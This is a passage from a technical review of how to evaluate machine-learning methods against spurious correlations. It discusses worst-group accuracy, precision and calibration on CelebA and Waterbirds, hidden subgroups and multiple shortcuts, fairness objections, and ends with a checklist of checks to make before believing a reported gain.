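Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute K on their own data, find the valid benchmark with the closest K and use the method that does best there. They tested this rule by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the developer's own. Of the three rules they compared, it had the highest worst-group accuracy, or tied for it, on five datasets. It beat the usual practice of choosing the method with the best average over all benchmarks (group DRO) by 0.2 to 2.2 points on six datasets, but lost by 0.9 points on Citybirds and 3.6 on MetaShift, for an average gain of 0.3 points. A simpler rule, choosing the method with the best average over only the valid benchmarks, picked class-balanced resampling every time and gained 0.8 points on average.

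The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin. To compute K, developers also need group labels and two training runs on their own data, and anyone who has those can compare a few methods directly. K may be more useful as a warning. For example, K was low on Dollar Street, a set of household photographs from different parts of the world, so methods for removing spurious correlations are probably the wrong remedy for its accuracy gaps between regions.

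Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because outside annotators sorted the people in it into two genders by appearance, which can harm people who don't fit either.

### Recall, precision and calibration

Recall is the share of a class's true members that a classifier finds, and precision is the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. Every example in the group "blond men" has the true label "blond", so accuracy on the group is the recall of "blond" among men. Calling a dark-haired man blond lowers the precision of "blond" among men, but the error counts toward the accuracy of the group "non-blond men". That group has 7,535 test portraits, so hundreds of such errors have little effect on its accuracy.

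The two invented classifiers below use the CelebA test counts.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women (9,767) | 95% | 90% |
| Non-blond men (7,535) | 99% | 92% |
| Blond women (2,480) | 85% | 92% |
| Blond men (180) | 45% | 90% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | **45%** | **90%** |
| Precision of "blond", everyone | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| Precision of "blond", men only | 52% | 21% |

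Classifier B has twice the worst-group accuracy. But 603 of the 765 men it labels blond are not blond, so nearly four in five of those labels are wrong.

Yang and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Across the models they trained, worst-group accuracy rose with group-balanced accuracy but had a strong negative linear correlation with worst-case precision. They find this alarming for medical diagnosis, where low precision means telling healthy patients they are ill.

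"Change is Hard: A Closer Look at Subpopulation Shift" calls the trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision fundamental, but a correlation across models doesn't prove that. The same correlation would appear if the models differed mainly in how readily they predict the rare label. A network with better features could improve both recall and precision, and a perfect one would score 100% on both. An evaluator can check whether a new method does more than shift the decision threshold by moving the older model's threshold until its worst-group accuracy matches the new model's, then comparing precision. If the two precisions are equal, the new method has only moved the threshold.

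Yang and colleagues name calibration as another quality that worst-group accuracy doesn't measure. A model is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 70%, about 70% are positive. Group balancing can easily upset calibration. Suppose a network's probabilities are exactly right for group-balanced data, in which blond and non-blond men are equally common. In the CelebA training set, non-blond men outnumber blond men by 48 to 1. In data with those proportions, only about 2% of the men given a 50% chance of being blond would be blond, and about 16% of those given a 90% chance. A developer who knows the real proportions can correct the probabilities by dividing the odds of being blond by 48. Anyone who uses the uncorrected probabilities to decide which cases need a second look will be badly misled.

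### When the rare group changes

Worst-group accuracy is a guaranteed minimum for overall accuracy only if the mix of examples within each group stays the same. Suppose a classifier is right about 92% of blond men without glasses and 56% of those with glasses. If 8% of blond men wear glasses, its accuracy on blond men is 89%. If half of them do, it is 74%, even though no group has become more or less common.

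*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* tested such changes on CelebA and Waterbirds. In CelebA, blond men wear glasses only in the changed test set. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after each change.

| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, changed | CelebA | CelebA, changed |
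|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 91.7% | 89.3% | 59.8% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| DFR, fitted on training data | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 56.3% |
| Hierarchical group DRO | 90.8% | 93.7% | 90.4% | 72.1% |

PDE ranked first on the usual CelebA test but fourth on the changed one. Its worst-group accuracy fell by 34.7 points, while its average accuracy fell by only 0.4. On Waterbirds the changes were smaller, and the two increases probably come from the mislabelled species. With corrected labels, the change lowers group DRO's score by 2.4 points and the hierarchical version's by 1.4.

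These tests are harsh. The changed CelebA training set has no blond men with glasses, so part of the drop is the familiar failure on missing groups. The researchers also designed the tests around the weakness their own method addresses, and PDE's score on the changed CelebA varied by 11 points between runs, so its exact rank is uncertain. But every method lost at least 18 points, so a two-point lead on the usual test is poor evidence about which method will do better when the rare group looks different.

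### When there is a second shortcut

A model that stops relying on one spurious attribute may rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found this on UrbanCars and ImageNet in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses a simple linear model to explain when this happens. The true feature contributes its strength $s_c$ to a total. Each spurious attribute $j$ adds its strength $s_j$ when it agrees with the label and subtracts it when it disagrees. An attribute contributes nothing if training has removed the model's reliance on it. The model is right about a group if the total is above zero.

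Take a version of UrbanCars in which the car's shape has strength 2, the background 3 and the extra object 2.5.

| Group | Nothing removed | Background removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and object both agree | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Only the background disagrees | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Only the object disagrees | 2.5 | **−0.5** | 2 |
| Both disagree | **−3.5** | **−0.5** | 2 |

Removing the background makes the model fail on cars where only the object is unusual. It had classified these correctly because the background influenced its prediction more than the misleading object did. Worst-group accuracy is 0% before and after, so it doesn't reflect the new failure. An evaluator who compared only usual with unusual backgrounds would see the accuracy gap close and might report a success, but the gap closes only because accuracy on usual backgrounds has fallen.

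Alavi proves that, in this model, removing another attribute never lowers worst-group accuracy, provided the groups cover every combination of attributes. A developer doesn't have to remove them all, because the classifier is right about every group once the true feature is stronger than the remaining attributes combined. If the object had strength 1, removing the background would be enough.

In Alavi's simulations of the linear model, 98.4% of the predicted drops in group accuracy occurred when every training example had the attribute randomised, but only 35% when half of them did. Alavi also trained deep networks on photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial cues added, and on a version of Waterbirds with two spurious attributes. Alavi reports that individual groups gained and lost accuracy as the theory predicts, while worst-group accuracy did not fall as training removed more cues.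 Because these images are assembled from separate parts, Alavi could change one cue without changing anything else, which is harder with ordinary photographs. The results are still a good reason to report accuracy for all eight UrbanCars groups, not just the worst.

### Gains at other groups' expense

In philosophy, the levelling-down objection is an argument against valuing equality for its own sake. A change that makes the better-off worse off and helps nobody increases equality, yet it is hard to see what is good about it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) credits the objection to Parfit and Crisp and applies it to fairness rules for algorithms. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) gives the example of a cancer screening programme, which could equalise its detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it serves better.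 This would help no patient.

The objection applies most directly to rules that reward a small gap between groups. Worst-group accuracy instead follows the maximin principle, which is to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) cites the point that maximin departs from equality only when this helps the worst-off group. A classifier with accuracies of 95% and 62% has higher worst-group accuracy than one with 60% on both groups, although its accuracies are less equal.

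Worst-group accuracy ignores accuracy on every group except the worst. A model with 95% accuracy on one group and 60% on the other scores the same as a model with 60% on both, so the metric doesn't penalise lowering the better group's accuracy to match the worse one's. A model with 62% on both scores higher than the first model, although it is 33 points less accurate on one group and only two points more accurate on the other.

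In Sagawa and colleagues' CelebA experiments, group DRO with early stopping raised worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 88.3% compared with standard training, but lowered average accuracy by 3 points. On the 19,962 test portraits, that is roughly 85 fewer mistakes on blond men and 600 more mistakes in total.

The argument for accepting lower average accuracy is that the average weights each person equally, so a small group barely affects it however badly the model performs on that group. After standard training, the model misclassified 59% of blond men, while the extra mistakes from group DRO are spread thinly over thousands of people. If nobody knows which groups the model will be used on, worst-group accuracy is also the only accuracy a developer can promise. The argument is weaker when the mix of groups in deployment is known and errors in the larger groups do serious harm.

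Mittelstadt and colleagues propose one compromise, a minimum rate for every group, which they call levelling up. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes another, a rule that combines equality with a separate floor for each group so that better-off groups can't be levelled down. An evaluator can apply the same idea by comparing each group's accuracy with its accuracy under standard training and reporting every group whose accuracy fell.

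### Unequal scores from a good model

A model can score low on one group without being flawed. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor usually scores differently across groups when the groups' data differ. In their paper, each group is a set of people, such as patients of one ethnicity, and contains both labels.

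Suppose a test result contains all the information a hospital has about a patient's risk of a disease. Some patients get a clear result, and the best prediction is right for 95% of them. The rest get an unclear result, which means a 40% risk of disease, so the best prediction is right for 60% of them. If 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 get clear results, the best possible accuracy is 88% for group 1 and 70.5% for group 2. No amount of training would close this gap, but a better test might.

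Pfohl and colleagues suggest a controlled comparison: reweighting the whole population to have the same mix of inputs as one group, then subtracting the model's accuracy on the reweighted population from its accuracy on the group. In the example, the model's accuracy is also 70.5% on a population reweighted to 30% clear results, so the difference is zero and the mix of results explains the whole gap.

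But a difference of zero doesn't rule out poor fit. Suppose a model always gives the less likely answer for unclear results, so it is right on only 40% of them. Its accuracy is 56.5% on both group 2 and the reweighted population. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison can't separate poor fit from differences in the data when the model is far from the best possible.

The method was tested on US census data. When the task was to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, differences in the recorded inputs explained much of the variation between racial and ethnic groups. They generally didn't when the task was to predict public health insurance coverage, and adding race or ethnicity as an input improved the model's predictions for nearly every group. This shows that the relationship between the recorded inputs and insurance coverage differs between groups.

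Selection bias can also make a high score misleading. If a hospital has outcomes only for patients whom a doctor chose to test, a model can be accurate on those records and inaccurate for everyone else. Detecting this from the records requires assumptions about how patients got into them.

The argument carries over only partly to groups like those in Waterbirds and CelebA, where everyone in a group has the same label. Accuracy on any one such group can reach 100%, since a classifier that always answers "blond" is right about every blond man. But answering "blond" more often lowers accuracy on non-blond men, so the limit applies to the groups jointly. To judge whether a low worst-group score reflects a fault, an evaluator needs some idea of what score is achievable. Standard training's 41% on CelebA clearly reflects a fault, because other methods reach about 90% with the same photographs,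 but it is much harder to tell whether 90% does too.

### Checks before believing a gain

1. **Compare the full group tables.** Convert each change into a number of test examples. If 20 more correct answers in the worst group came with 500 more errors elsewhere, decide whether the trade suits the application.
2. **Rule out simple explanations.** The lead should exceed the noise, and the baselines should include group subsampling with equal tuning. A change in the training mix alone may also be enough. In the theoretical model in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, training on balanced groups gives a group-balanced accuracy of 92.1%, and a tenth of the 117,649 mixes tried gave more than 91.8%.
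3. **Move the old model's threshold.** If that closes the gap in worst-group accuracy, the new method hasn't improved the features.
4. **Work out precision with realistic proportions.** Use the share of each group expected in deployment, and check the probabilities too if anyone will act on them.
5. **Split the worst group by another recorded attribute.** Look for a part with much lower accuracy, such as blond men with glasses, and treat a part with only a few examples as a lead to follow up.
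6. **Cross the known spurious attributes.** A rise for unusual backgrounds should not come with a fall for unusual objects.
7. **Look for a second benchmark.** Choose one with a different kind of cue and more groups than Waterbirds. If the method leads only where the cue is easy to learn, limit the claim to such cues.
8. **Ask what score is achievable.** Try people, or a model trained on many more examples of the weak group, and check the group's labels by hand.
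9. **Keep the claim to the groups tested.** A gain on rare groups is no evidence about groups missing from the list or from the training data.
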